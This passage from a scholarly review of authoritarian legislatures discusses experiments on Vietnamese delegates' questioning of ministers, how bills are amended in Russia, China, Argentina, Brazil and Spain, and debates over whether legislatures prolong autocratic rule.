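Full-time local nominees hear complaints regularly at their provincial offices and have time to follow them up. Central nominees mostly owe their careers to institutions in Hanoi. Nguyễn Sĩ Dũng, then vice-chairman of the assembly's office, wrote that executive officials should not sit in the assembly, because they cannot question their boss.

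The column on criticism partly reflects which delegates speak. When Malesky and Schuler looked only at delegates who had asked a question, the gap in criticism between full-time and part-time delegates shrank and could have been due to chance. Full-time local nominees clearly ask more questions, but it is unclear whether their typical question is harsher.

Competition at the last election had a smaller effect. Delegates who had won narrowly didn't ask more questions than those from safe seats, but a larger share of their questions was critical. Each extra percentage point of the vote went with a critical share about 0.3 points lower, so a delegate elected with 55 per cent would have a critical share about 9 points higher than one elected with 85 per cent. When Malesky and Schuler had journalists from four major news outlets rate how harsh the questions were, the effect of competition disappeared.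 Delegates from close races may criticise often but mildly. Malesky and Schuler thought this criticism might be meant more to impress voters than to change policy.

Delegates who depended less on the central government were generally bolder. Those from provinces that relied on its funding criticised less, while southerners and the few delegates outside the Party asked more questions. Private entrepreneurs were among the most critical, but they seldom spoke in the name of local voters. They may have been representing business instead, which would still fit the co-optation view.

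This evidence shows which delegates speak, but not why. A province might give its full-time posts to people who are already outspoken, in which case making a quiet delegate full-time would change little. The evidence on close races has a similar problem, because an election board that allows real competition may also pick better candidates.

The silent majority of delegates is also useful to the leadership. When many delegates attacked a plan for Hanoi to annex the neighbouring province of Hà Tây, the leadership won the vote by calling on those who had said nothing to support it. The leadership can therefore let a few dozen delegates criticise its plans with little risk of losing a vote.

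### What happened when citizens could check

Query sessions are televised, but following a particular delegate used to be difficult. Most viewers saw only highlights, and the authorities told journalists each week which stories to avoid. The official transcripts came in files of 200 pages or more. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested the effect of making each delegate's record easy to find.

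They worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper. They excluded Politburo members, chose 144 delegates at random to have their own pages on its website, and compared them with 318 who had none. From January to May 2010, the newspaper introduced two delegates a day with photographs and biographies. During the session that followed, it updated a scorecard for each of these delegates daily. The scorecard showed the delegate's number of speeches and questions, how many questions were critical or concerned local interests, and how the delegate compared with the best, worst and average. Readers viewed the column 1.3 million times before the session began.

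Publicity of this kind often makes politicians in democracies work harder, but it had no effect on average in Vietnam. Malesky and colleagues compared each delegate's behaviour with their record in earlier sessions, and found that the group with web pages changed no more than the group without them.

The average seems to conceal a difference between provinces. Delegates with pages asked fewer questions, and fewer critical ones, where more people had internet subscriptions. With the coefficients rounded, the result for questions is

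effect of a page = 0.27 − 0.18 × (internet subscriptions per 100 residents)

The average delegate with a page came from a province with about 1.4 subscriptions per 100 residents, where the effect is close to zero. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about 8, the formula gives roughly one fewer question per delegate, and the share of critical questions fell by about 12 percentage points. These figures compare the 2010 session with the one just before it. The estimated effects are less than half as large when the 2010 session is compared with the average of all five earlier sessions.

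Delegates with online pages in provinces with widespread internet access did not withdraw altogether. They gave more speeches in debates on bills, as one would expect if they wanted to appear active while avoiding conflict. These debates involve technical matters, such as who should inspect food, and seldom embarrass a minister.

The result on internet access is more speculative than the average result because Malesky and colleagues randomly assigned the web pages but not internet access. The comparison between delegates with and without pages is fair within Hanoi, but the experiment can't show why pages had more effect there than in a poor rural province. More readers may have meant more pressure. But the leaders of provinces with more internet access are also closer to the top of the Party, and those of the two big cities sit in the Politburo, so they may have had their own reasons to keep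 delegates quiet. When the researchers replaced internet access with provincial income or central transfers, the pattern did not appear, which makes wealth alone an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out the influence of ambitious provincial leaders. The largest effects also depend on only two cities.

At the 2011 election, the authorities were also 9.5 percentage points less likely to renominate a delegate with a page, when the usual chance was about 36 per cent. Counting both renomination and the vote itself, delegates with pages were about 10 points less likely to keep their seats. The comparison is between two randomly chosen groups, so it doesn't depend on internet access, but the result is only weakly significant.

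Officials, rather than voters, were probably responsible. Renominated delegates with pages won nearly as often as those without, and citizens in their districts were no more likely to spoil their ballots and reported similar confidence in the assembly. Officials also seem to have punished delegates who kept asking questions despite the publicity. For delegates without a page, each question was associated with nearly 5 percentage points more of the vote, but this advantage vanished for those with one. Each question from a delegate with a page also lowered the chance of promotion by 4 or 5 points, from about 22 per cent.

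These last findings are much less certain because delegates decided for themselves whether to keep talking. Those who foresaw trouble had probably gone quiet already, and those who carried on may have differed in other ways that hurt their careers. Malesky and colleagues warn that their results on punishment should not be treated as conclusive.

### Telling delegates what citizens think

A delegate might stay silent out of fear, or because they don't know what people at home want. Malesky, Todd and colleagues (2019) tested the second possibility in *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes*, the working-paper version of an article that Todd and his co-authors published in 2021.

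Before a 2018 debate on the Education Law, researchers had cards posted to randomly chosen delegates. Of the 470 delegates in the experiment, 143 received the opinions of citizens in their province, 146 received those of local firms, and 181 received neither. Each card gave five percentages from respected annual surveys, on matters such as the quality of schools. A state university sent the cards on its official letterhead because people inside and outside the assembly had advised that delegates would ignore unofficial mail.

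| | No card | Citizens' opinions | Firms' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they were ready to debate the law | 48% | 71% | 58% |
| Spoke about it | 41% | 51% | 46% |
| Named their own province when speaking | 3% | 9% | 8% |

There are two reasons to heavily discount the large effect in the first row. Usable answers to this question are missing for more than a third of the delegates. Delegates who had received a card also felt about 14 points readier to debate two farming laws that the cards didn't mention, perhaps because they guessed that somebody was watching them. Allowing for this wider increase, Malesky and colleagues put the specific effect of the citizens' card at 9 points instead of 23.

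The evidence on speaking is more useful because it concerns what delegates did. Seeing citizens' opinions raised a delegate's chance of speaking by about 10 percentage points, though this is on the edge of statistical significance. Most of the increase came in the televised session with the education minister. The effect was also stronger where more delegates from the same province had the same card, perhaps because they felt more confident. The effect on what delegates said is less clear. They seemed more likely to talk about subjects such as school fees, but no more likely to cite the articles of the law that the cards covered.

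Firms' opinions had no clear effect on delegates' preparation or speaking. Firms may still have influence, since a business owner who knows the right official may not need a delegate to make a speech.

The researchers' practical difficulties suggest how hard it is for an ordinary citizen to influence a debate. They had meant to study the Labour Code, but the assembly kept postponing it without notice. Contact details were public for only 69 delegates, and an assistant needed several weeks to find the rest. In the same year, the assembly's Standing Committee stopped most provinces from holding their own caucuses and grouped them in threes and fours, with no obvious geographical logic. A poor mountain province in the north, for example, met with an oil-producing one on the southern coast. The official reason was to encourage new conversations, but some analysts suspected the aim was to weaken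 provincial leaders. The change does make it harder for a delegation to agree on local demands.

The result poses one problem for the information view. Many delegates had said in workshops that they wanted to understand their constituents better but couldn't do so without help, and the leadership could read the same surveys, whose reports already went to the assembly every year. The experiment shows that delegates will pass on public opinion once they have it, but it doesn't show that the leaders learn anything new from them.

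### Reminders of elections and of Party orders

The Labour Code finally came up for debate in May 2019, and Malesky and colleagues used the debate to study why delegates respond. They again sent out cards with the views of citizens or firms. The two groups disagreed on some points. Forty per cent of firms but only 16 per cent of citizens supported making workers give notice before they quit. The cards left out workers' organisations, partly because collective bargaining is sensitive in a single-party regime.

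This time the covering letters differed too. About half reminded delegates that voters follow the assembly's discussions and that elections are becoming more competitive. The others said that the Party and the assembly wanted citizens' or firms' opinions taken into account, and cited a 2012 resolution saying so. Between 72 and 81 delegates received each combination of card and letter. Of the 158 who received neither, 41 per cent spoke about the law. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of speaking.

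| | Letter about elections | Letter about the Party and assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' opinions | +15.2 points | +5.1 points |
| Firms' opinions | +0.6 points | +7.1 points |

Only the first figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Delegates in that group were also 12.7 points more likely to criticise a proposed amendment and 8.2 points more likely to make a suggestion that matched the final law. A match doesn't prove that the delegate caused the change, since the drafters might have made it anyway.

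The figures are too imprecise to support Malesky and colleagues' conclusion that the reminder of elections accounts for the whole response to citizens' opinions. The two estimates for citizens' opinions are about 10 points apart, but each has a standard error of more than 8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Delegates also hear constantly what the Party wants, so one more letter about it may change nothing even if Party orders matter a great deal. A reminder of an election two years away may have more effect because the election is easier to forget.

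### Hoping for promotion

Citizens' opinions combined with the election letter raised speaking by about 22 points among delegates from safe seats, compared with 4 points among those from competitive ones. Among central nominees, whom the authorities place in easier districts, the rise was about 31 points, compared with 8 for local nominees. So even if the election letter did work, delegates' fear of losing their seats doesn't seem to be the reason, because that fear should have made the letter work best on those who had only just won.

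Malesky and colleagues explain this with their *cadre advancement theory*, in which Party leaders treat election results as a measure of an official's popularity and promote those who do well. A delegate with a safe seat may therefore still want a landslide. Each district elects two or three people, so a candidate who comes third out of five can still win a seat, and a delegate who only wanted to stay in the assembly would have no reason to seek a higher place.

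Senior officials seem to care about their vote shares, which newspapers print. One demanded a correction when a paper gave his winning share in 2016 as 68.32 per cent instead of 86.32, an error that put him behind two other leaders. But fear of defeat can't be a strong motive for most incumbents who get back on the ballot, since 94 per cent of those who ran that year won.

Promotion is the better explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had not planned to test it. Only 95 central nominees took part, so the group that received both citizens' opinions and the election letter probably included about 16 of them. The pattern might also arise because some delegates were going to speak anyway, so a letter could do little to change their behaviour. Delegates from competitive seats already spoke more often, and three-quarters of full-time local nominees spoke on the Labour Code,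 compared with 39 per cent of everyone else.

Delegates who want promotion may also have reason to stay quiet. In 2010, delegates who questioned ministers while the public could follow their scores seem to have damaged their prospects. In 2019, delegates spoke mostly in closed caucuses, where they could support popular positions on labour contracts without embarrassing a minister on television. An ambitious delegate might therefore sensibly speak up in caucus but agree with ministers in public.

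### Confidence votes and the fate of ministers

Malesky, Schuler and Tran mention that in 2003, seven years before Nguyễn Minh Thuyết made his request about the prime minister, a delegate asked for a confidence vote on the education minister after a particularly poor performance. Confidence votes have since become a regular part of the assembly's work. Thiem Bui, an official at the assembly's research institute whom Malesky and colleagues cite, says the Party wants these votes and the query sessions to check the power of the prime minister and cabinet.

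This is a serious power on paper, but the ministers known to have left office did so after scandals and hostile questions, not after losing a vote. Đào Đình Bình resigned as transport minister after failing to defend his part in a major corruption case. Malesky and Schuler report that some analysts also connect the dismissals of an education minister and an environment minister to poor performances in query sessions.

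It is hard to tell how much the delegates contributed. A minister involved in a corruption case may lose office whether or not anybody asks about it in the assembly, and the Party's leaders decide who holds high office. Delegates have sometimes used votes on appointments to show displeasure. In 2006 only 57 per cent approved Hồ Nghĩa Dũng as a minister, which many observers took as a warning to the leadership, but he still got the job. By 2010 the assembly had rejected the Party's choice for a senior post only twice.

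Smaller consequences are perhaps more typical. After delegates asked sharp questions about cheating in university entrance exams, education officials merged those exams with the school-leaving exams to make them easier to supervise. In June 2009 delegates pressed a deputy prime minister about a Chinese company's bauxite mine, and the Party then promised the assembly regular written reports on the project. The mine went ahead. Its critics outside the assembly already included General Võ Nguyên Giáp, the country's most famous soldier, so the leadership had little need for delegates to inform it of the opposition.

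One exchange looks more like a transfer of information, although its subject, telephone bills, was politically very safe. Cao Thành Văn, a delegate from Bạc Liêu, asked what the government would do for customers whom phone companies had overcharged. The minister ignored the question. When Văn repeated it, the minister admitted that he had no information and asked delegates to send him details.

### How Schuler would read the results

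Schuler co-wrote the first two studies, which treated the query sessions as a form of co-optation. His later theory, that the assembly displays strength and directs blame at the government, can explain much of the same evidence.

During the economic crisis of 2008, delegates asked the finance minister 87 questions, 58 per cent of them critical. Under a quarter of the questions to the ministers of agriculture and industry, who faced even more questions over the period, were critical. Schuler could say that the Party let the finance minister take the blame because everyone knew about rising prices. That is plausible, but citizens were presumably also complaining more about prices, so delegates who only passed on complaints would have been just as critical.

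The web pages fit his theory better. The Party controls the television highlights, whereas anybody could use the scorecards to see which delegates were attacking the government. He would also expect questions to drop where the pages probably had the most readers, as they did if that result is right.

The experiments with opinion cards are harder for Schuler to explain. In both, delegates who learned what citizens wanted apparently spoke up more, without any obvious cue from the leadership. His better reply would be that the Party had already opened schools and labour contracts for debate, so delegates could use citizens' views at little risk. He could also reply that delegates took an official-looking letter as a sign that comments were welcome, but this is less convincing because the cards with firms' opinions came from the same university and had no clear effect.

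The closed caucuses also provide some evidence against him, since speeches made for display need an audience. Delegates made 87 per cent of their speeches on the Labour Code in these caucuses, whose transcripts are not public, and asked the labour minister only three questions in the query session. The comparison is imperfect because caucuses have no time limits, so delegates say more there, and because they were discussing clauses of a bill instead of a minister's failures. Also, in the Education Law experiment, the extra speaking came mainly on television.

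The four studies support a modest version of the information view. Some delegates, especially full-time ones based in the provinces, carry ordinary grievances upward, and others might do so if they knew more about what citizens wanted. The Party limits this by deciding who can stand, which subjects are open to debate and whose career advances. It remains unclear how often the leaders learn anything new from delegates.

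## Does the chamber change laws?

Delegates can criticise a bill at length without changing it. Most autocratic legislatures must vote on new laws, but few are equipped to write them. Williamson and Magaloni (2020), in *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes*, used V-Dem scores for about 3,700 country-years of autocratic rule between 1946 and 2010. The legislature had strong committees that shaped policy in only a small share of these country-years, and legislators had paid staff with policy expertise in fewer than a third. One might therefore expect these legislatures to change bills very little.

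### Russian ministries carry on arguing

Budget bills in autocracies often change while they are in parliament. Noble (2018), in *New research shows even authoritarian regimes struggle to pass laws*, looked at Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development data on 33 non-democracies. About three-quarters of the countries that supplied data reported that spending figures changed at this stage. Some of these changes may be routine, such as a finance ministry correcting an outdated forecast. *Amending budget bills in the Russian State Duma*, which covers the budgets for 2002 to 2016, considers technical updating as one explanation, alongside legislators' influence and conflict inside the executive.

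To find out who was responsible, Noble compared the original and final texts of 837 bills that Russia's president or government submitted between 2008 and 2013 and that became law. He found that bills were usually amended. In June 2013, for instance, the government's side sent the State Duma, the lower house, a two-page bill on registering aircraft. By October it had grown to 65 pages, many of them on tax. This bill would score very high on a measure of how much the text changed, but the changes are unlikely to reflect deputies' objections to the aircraft rules. Somebody probably used a bill already on its way through the Duma to pass a tax package.

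Noble concluded from both statistics and case studies that the changes came from disagreements within the executive, not from deputies. Ministers in a hurry may send a bill to the Duma before they have finished negotiating, and settle the rest there. A minister may also first learn of a colleague's bill when it reaches the Duma, because the colleague kept it out of cabinet discussions. The Duma's several readings then give the excluded minister time to object.

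A bill on tax crimes, which Williamson and Magaloni recount from Noble's research, went through these stages:

1. Someone proposed changing how the authorities prosecute tax crimes. The government opposed the idea and rejected it.
2. President Vladimir Putin submitted the bill to the Duma himself.
3. Ministers now discovered that Putin supported the policy they had turned down.
4. While the bill went through the Duma, officials slowed it down and had it amended.
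5. The amended bill became law.

The Duma mostly contributed time and publicity. If Putin had issued a decree instead, ministers might have learned of it too late to change anything. Noble (2020) argues in *Authoritarian Amendments* that legislatures in this way help members of a divided executive monitor one another and hold colleagues to what they have agreed. This resembles Boix and Svolik's model, in which allies meet to check on the ruler, except that here subordinates mostly check on one another.

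Open criticism from deputies can be misleading too. Deputies criticised a government bill that would have made Promsvyazbank the main bank for Russia's defence industry, even though they aren't supposed to criticise government bills. Riddle's *Volodin's Duma Cabinet 2.0* traced the dispute to the executive. The Ministry of Finance had drafted the bill on Putin's orders, and the Ministry of Defence and Rostec, a state corporation, were resisting it.

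Official sponsorship records don't reliably show where a bill or amendment came from. According to PSA Parliaments (2017), Russia's presidents introduced fewer bills than almost any other kind of sponsor between 2012 and mid-2015, and the Kremlin has sometimes had deputies introduce its bills to hide their origin. An amendment in a deputy's name may likewise come from a ministry. Noble's case studies are therefore more valuable than his count of altered bills, which also leaves out bills that never became law. In his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'*, Noble (2015) examined failed bills too and argued that the executive may also use the Duma to kill its own proposals.

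### Chinese agencies recruit deputies

A Chinese agency may need deputies' help before a bill exists. Lü, Liu and Li (2020), in *Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature*, studied education policy in the NPC and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, using evidence from 1983 to 2007. They found that powerful agencies used members of both bodies as proxies, who formed a coalition, drafted a proposal that suited the agency and submitted it. Members with employment ties to the Ministry of Education joined coalitions on education more often than other members.

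Although a minister can write to the leadership directly, Williamson and Magaloni argue that a coalition of deputies shows the top of the Party how strongly part of the elite wants a policy. Any minister can say that a reform is urgent, but getting many deputies to put their names to it takes some effort.

This is a kind of information view, but the information is about what officials want rather than what citizens want. That makes it harder to interpret Truex's finding that NPC deputies' proposals match opinion in their provinces. The education ministry wants more money for schools, and parents may want it too, so a proposal for it could come from either. The employment ties are ambiguous as well. A former teacher may join an education coalition because the ministry asked, or just because he or she knows about schools.

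Mexico's long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party built a similar arrangement into the legislature itself by giving seats to confederations of peasants, workers and popular organisations. Each group in the ruling coalition had its own legislators to argue for it.

Disputes between agencies can also hold up laws. Truex found that 48 per cent of Chinese laws did not pass within the period set in the legislative plan, and that about 12 per cent took more than ten years, according to NPC Observer's *Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018). He attributes the differences to divisions in the ruling coalition and sudden bursts of public attention. His main case is the Food Safety Law, where government bodies fought over jurisdiction and public concern helped to force a decision. These delays don't show that the NPC itself resisted the laws, because ministries write many of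 the drafts and may still be arguing over the text when the planned date passes.

Yang, Yu and Liu found that bills in China's NPC tended to change more when they had the Party's attention and the public was concerned, and less when authority was fragmented among agencies. In their account of the Food Safety Law, rivalry between agencies produced vague drafting, and public concern then weakened the agencies' control and made agreement easier. Perhaps ministries that can't agree leave a bill vague or let it wait, and the text changes only when somebody above them wants a result. Noble's explanation, that conflict between ministries leads to amendments, may therefore work best where ministers can take a quarrel into the chamber without first having to settle it.

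### Argentina, Spain and Brazil

The political scientists Alejandro Bonvecchi and Emilia Simison think the balance between factions in the elite coalition determines how much a legislature can do. Their book, *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism* (2026), compares three dictatorships that left good archives. In their theory, a faction is strong if it is united and *embedded*, meaning based in an organisation, such as a navy, that gives its members their own resources and careers.

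Perez Quiroga (2026), in a review also titled *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, sets out the reasoning. If several factions are strong, each can credibly threaten the others, so none can impose its will without risking a violent response. They are better off with a collective leadership and a legislature that must take part in making laws. A faction that is much stronger than the rest has no such worry. The theory therefore predicts three types of legislature:

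- **Balanced factions** produce a *reviser*, which amends and rejects a significant share of the executive's bills and can block policies that the dictator prefers.
- **Unbalanced factions** produce a *notary*, which may amend bills but rarely rejects one.
- **Unstable factions** produce a legislature that moves between the two.

#### Argentina's officers as legislators

Argentina's military regime of 1976 to 1983 balanced power among the army, navy and air force. A junta of their commanders stood above the president, and the three services divided the ministries and provinces among themselves. They also created a Legislative Advisory Commission (CAL, from its Spanish initials), with three senior officers from each service. It was unelected, so scholars often don't count it as a legislature. Simison (2023), in *Legislaturas y disputa por las políticas públicas en dictadura y democracia*,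 does count it, because the regime's rules required its involvement in passing any law. The president could not legislate by decree.

The regime's rules laid down the following steps:

1. A ministry or the high command of one of the services submitted a bill.
2. A subcommittee looked at it, and the CAL decided whether it was of "significant importance". If not, the bill went straight up for approval.
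3. The subcommittee studied an important bill further, and the full CAL then recommended by majority vote what to do with it.
4. If the president disagreed with the recommendation, the junta decided.

In March 1979, General Jorge Videla's government proposed a new way of sharing tax revenue with the provinces. The provincial governors, who were also officers, objected in letters and meetings. *Legislating with the autocrat?* (Bonvecchi and Simison 2026) describes how the CAL then rejected a crucial part of the bill, which the final law left out. According to Perez Quiroga, the air force used the CAL to turn the bill into the opposite of what the government had proposed.

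Researchers can check how typical this was in the CAL's archive, which has a folder on every bill. Some folders run from the first memo inside a ministry to the final recommendation. Bonvecchi and Simison (2017), in *Una dictadura sin centro*, found that the junta accepted 82 per cent of the CAL's recommendations on important bills. The CAL recommended rejecting 16 per cent of the important economic bills and approving the rest, and it wanted changes to four-fifths of those it approved.

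Simison compares the overall record with Brazil's under military rule from 1964 to 1985:

| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Executive bills that did not become law | 23% | 8% |
| Executive bills that the chamber expressly rejected | 3% | 1.35% |
| Executive bills to which the chamber proposed changes | 49% | 43% |

The 2017 article describes all of Argentina's 23 per cent as rejections and contrasts them with an average defeat rate of 8 per cent for autocracies between 1969 and 1999. But the CAL expressly rejected only 3 per cent. The rest would include bills that it sent back, asked the executive to withdraw or never classified. A dropped bill counts as a defeat if the minister gave it up because the CAL objected, but not if the policy was simply out of date. The true defeat rate is therefore between 3 and 23 per cent. That could still be high for an autocracy, but the comparison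 with 8 per cent is less striking than it looks.

#### Brazil's Congress between influence and closure

Brazil's generals kept an elected Congress, though the elections were not fully free. Its members proposed changes nearly as often as the CAL did. About a third of the deputies who got an amendment or a replacement text through the lower house belonged to the opposition.

Brazil's president had far more ways around Congress than Argentina's had around the CAL. Brazil's presidents issued 1.18 decree-laws for every bill they sent to Congress. They vetoed 6 per cent of their own bills after Congress passed them, usually in part, and Congress overrode a tenth of those vetoes. The regime also removed 186 deputies and 9 senators in 22 purges. Bonvecchi and Simison connect these swings to the army's hard and soft lines. According to Perez Quiroga, Congress could frustrate fiscal policy and force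 constitutional changes when the officers in the executive were less united and embedded, but risked closure or a purge when they were more so.

A comparison of two kinds of law complicates the ranking of Argentina above Brazil. Both regimes wanted to end rent controls. Argentina's rent law banned the executive from ever intervening in rents again, and the CAL changed almost nothing in it. Brazil's Congress deleted a similar ban and made other changes, mainly under pressure from opposition members and interest groups. A later bill to tidy up Brazil's rent laws took almost five years, during which citizens wrote to legislators demanding protection as voters.

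The pattern was reversed for banking. Argentina's bill was among the most debated in the CAL, whose members met with business groups and made substantial changes that went against several of the economic team's aims. Brazil's military government got its banking reform through in under a year, after an earlier version had spent more than 14 years in Congress.

Simison's explanation is that voters notice rents but not bank regulation. Elected members had to pay attention to tenants, while officers appointed by their commanders could ignore them. Lobbyists could reach both chambers. So the balance of factions may help explain how often a chamber changes bills, but which bills it changes seems to depend a good deal on who chooses its members.

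#### Spain's Cortes under Franco

In November 1957, the government of the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco sent the parliament, the Cortes, a bill to overhaul the country's tax and spending rules. Members proposed 44 amendments. Franco refused most of them, and the law passed essentially as his government had written it.

In their chapter *Spain*, Bonvecchi and Simison (2026) describe Franco's Cortes as fairly typical. Members amended a share of the government's bills but rarely rejected any, and could not impose a significant change of policy. Franco's coalition included Falangists, Catholics, monarchists and technocrats, but only his own faction was consistently united and embedded. He learned from the amendments how much dissent a bill had provoked, so he could decide what to keep before the opposition hardened. He never had to dissolve the Cortes or purge its members. He could bypass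 it by decree on many matters, although the regime's own law required him to send it bills on some subjects.

#### Were Argentina's factions strong?

Historians of Argentina may dispute this account's description of the factions. Novaro (2026), in *Una dictadura sin dictadores*, a commentary on Bonvecchi and Simison's Spanish-language book about the regime, agrees that officers followed the power-sharing rules with surprising consistency. But he denies that the factions were strong. None kept its identity and leaders throughout, and senior officers changed sides from one issue to the next. Even the hardliners, who commanded the most troops, never had a clear leader. He thinks officers held to the rules because they feared their quarrels would turn into open fighting.

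If Novaro is right, half of the theory holds. No faction could dominate, so the officers needed a forum in which each faction could block the others. But a stalemate among weak factions would have created the same need, so the factions didn't have to be united or embedded. The three armed services fit the definition of an embedded group better than the factions do, because they had their own troops and careers whatever their officers thought about economics.

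With three countries, it's also hard to separate the effect of balanced factions from the effects of whatever came with them. *Legislative Institutions and Performance in Authoritarian Regimes* (Bonvecchi), an earlier article, credited the CAL's influence to several features at once, including the collective executive and the three-way division of power. Perez Quiroga adds that the book relies on national historians to identify the factions, which will be difficult to repeat in countries where historians disagree. The reasoning may also be circular if historians call factions balanced partly because the factions blocked one another's plans.

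### Mutual restraint in Kyrgyzstan

A chamber's ability to change bills probably also depends on how far members dare to go when they disagree. Hummel's *Mutual Restraint* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which deputies keep their criticism mild or infrequent enough to stay within the regime's limits, and the regime leaves criticism alone when little is at stake. Deputies get some room to object, while the regime learns something about what people want and gives possible opponents a reason to stay inside the system.

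Hummel tests this bargain using data on how deputies voted and which bills passed in Kyrgyzstan's parliament, the Jogorku Kenesh, between 2016 and 2020. The data fit the bargain, since deputies often moderated their dissent and the regime mostly left low-stakes criticism unpunished. Hummel's account goes beyond Truex's idea of representation within bounds because it includes the ruler's restraint in the explanation.

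A successful bargain is hard to observe. If deputies never cross the limit, nobody finds out where it is or what would happen to them if they did. Mild criticism could also have another cause. Engvall, in *Kyrgyzstan's Poison Parliament*, describes the same parliament as a marketplace for corrupt deals, in which parties served particular business interests. A deputy who is there to make money has little reason to attack the regime over policy, with or without a bargain. Cases in which deputies misjudged the limit would help to distinguish the two explanations. If Hummel is right, the regime should punish those deputies for how serious their criticism was, and others should then become more careful about similar subjects.

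### What would show a limit on the ruler?

A legislature could rewrite half of a country's laws without stopping the ruler from doing anything he wants. Ministries, governors and state companies benefit from being able to object to a bill there before it takes effect. The ruler benefits too, because rival officials find the flaws in each other's plans, and he may not much mind which of them wins. A high rate of amendment is therefore good evidence that the chamber affects policy, but not that it constrains top leaders.

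Better evidence would be a law that the ruler personally wanted but had to do without because the chamber refused it. Putin's bill on tax crimes is a rare case where outsiders can tell that the ruler, and not just a ministry, wanted the law, but Putin got that law, with amendments. Whether the amendments limited him depends on how much he cared about the parts that officials changed.

A refusal is weaker evidence that the chamber limits the ruler if the ruler can get the same result another way. Franco and the Brazilian generals could legislate by decree, so losing in the chamber might only delay them. It also matters what the ruler does to the chamber afterwards. Brazil's Congress defied the military in 1967–1968, and the regime closed it for a time and then purged it. Kuwait's Emir usually left the assembly in place after his ministers lost a vote, which is better evidence of a limit, though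 many of those votes were about giving citizens money.

The bill also has to concern a subject on which defeat would be a serious loss for the ruler. Most of the Russian and Chinese evidence is about taxes, budgets, schools and food. Before the CAL existed, Argentina's junta had already imposed the repressive laws it had planned for the coup, and the CAL merely ratified them. The CAL also had no say over the 1982 war in the South Atlantic, because war was a matter for the junta and the high commands.

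Argentina still comes closest to passing this test, because its president had no decree power and sometimes lost on policies he cared about. But he didn't rule alone. The three commanders ranked above him and could replace their officers on the CAL at will. When the CAL defeated Videla's government, one part of the ruling group was stopping another. This roughly fits the view that legislatures bind rulers to their allies, and here the allies had troops. If all three commanders had wanted the same law, their nine subordinates on the CAL would have been very unlikely to block it.

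As in Kuwait, some limits would never appear in the record, because ministers may hold back a bill they expect to lose. Argentina's economic team hurried a first package of measures through in the regime's first month, before the CAL started work, which suggests that the team expected trouble. Ministers who expect trouble later may weaken their bills before submitting them. The chamber will then have little left to amend and will look like a rubber stamp from outside. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see what ministries first wanted and what they removed before submitting the bill. The CAL's folders sometimes show this, because they include the first memos, but most autocracies keep such papers secret.

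## Do legislatures prolong autocratic rule or restrain rulers?

Gandhi and Przeworski, among others, have reported that autocrats last longer when several parties sit in the legislature. This could mean that the seats keep potential opponents quiet, or that the chamber gives allies a reason to trust the ruler. Thomas Pepinsky sets out a more sceptical reading in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (Pepinsky 2013). He argues that researchers have ignored older theories in which parties and legislatures are *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they are by-products of who already holds power and wealth and have no effect of their own. In the strictest version, closing the parliament would change nothing important if everyone kept the same troops, money and followers.

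### How a useless parliament can look useful

A hypothetical example shows why long rule is weak evidence of a parliament's effect. Among 200 rulers, 100 are secure and have a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year, while 100 are insecure and have a 20 per cent chance. Parliaments don't change these chances, but secure rulers fear them less, so 80 secure rulers have opened one, compared with only 20 insecure rulers.

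| | With a parliament | Without a parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rulers | 80, of whom 4 fall | 20, of whom 1 falls |
| Insecure rulers | 20, of whom 4 fall | 80, of whom 16 fall |
| All rulers | 8 of 100 fall | 17 of 100 fall |

A researcher who can't tell the secure rulers from the insecure ones will see that rulers with parliaments face half as much danger as those without, and may well conclude that parliaments cause the difference.

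In comments collected in *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?* (Jensen 2012), Victor Menaldo of the University of Washington suggests that dictators turn to legislatures once their regime has stabilised somewhat, because the elite needs years to see the worth of a new chamber.

The co-optation view implies the opposite, that rulers hand out seats because somebody threatens them. Suppose 80 of the insecure rulers have parliaments and only 20 of the secure ones do, and that a parliament halves any ruler's risk. Then 8.5 per cent of rulers with a parliament fall each year, against 8 per cent of those without, so parliaments look useless even though they halve the risk. Pepinsky's objection is therefore a reason to distrust simple comparisons, which can overstate or understate the effect of legislatures, but it doesn't show that legislatures have no effect.

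Pepinsky also argues, in an essay for *Varieties of Authoritarianism* (Hallerberg and Kayser 2014), a newsletter issue on types of autocracy, that if a country's institutions reflect a balance among its own groups, the same institution will do very different things in different regimes, and an average across all of them may describe none of them. In Indonesia under President Soeharto, anyone who wanted to influence policy needed access to Soeharto or his circle. Pepinsky quotes a common saying about the legislators' job, which he translates as "show up, sit down, shut up, get paid".

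Russia is probably the sceptics' best example. Thomas Remington, another contributor to Jensen's collection, recalls that President Boris Yeltsin's opponents dominated the legislature in the 1990s and often blocked his bills. The constitution of 1993 remained in force under Vladimir Putin, but by 2003 the same legislature readily passed whatever he proposed, so the formal rules can't explain the change.

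But Russia also shows a flaw in the strict version. When the legislature blocked Yeltsin, he sometimes ruled by decree, sometimes compromised and sometimes got nothing. His opponents had followers outside the chamber, but they stopped his laws with their votes inside it. A legislature may need outside support to have any power, and still let its members use that support in ways they otherwise couldn't. Likewise, in Boix and Svolik's model, meetings protect the elite only if the elite could revolt.

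### The length of a ruler's stay

Gandhi and Przeworski anticipated part of the problem in their 2007 article. They expected rulers with weak oppositions to do well without a legislature, so they used their statistical model to predict what institutions each ruler needed. Rulers with fewer institutions than predicted were more likely to lose power.

This is better than a plain comparison, but the prediction depends on what the ruler inherited. If a general seizes power and shuts a multiparty parliament, the model will probably classify him as having fewer institutions than predicted. But he is also a new ruler who has just shown that a coup can succeed. If he falls two years later, his lack of a parliament may have had nothing to do with it.

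Opposition groups also choose whether to take part in a regime's institutions. Courtenay Conrad, in Jensen's collection as well, points out that powerful groups often refuse, which wins them more valuable concessions but exposes them to more repression. Rulers with opposition parties in the legislature may therefore face more accommodating opponents, which would help them survive even if giving those parties seats had no effect.

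### Coups by insiders and coups by outsiders

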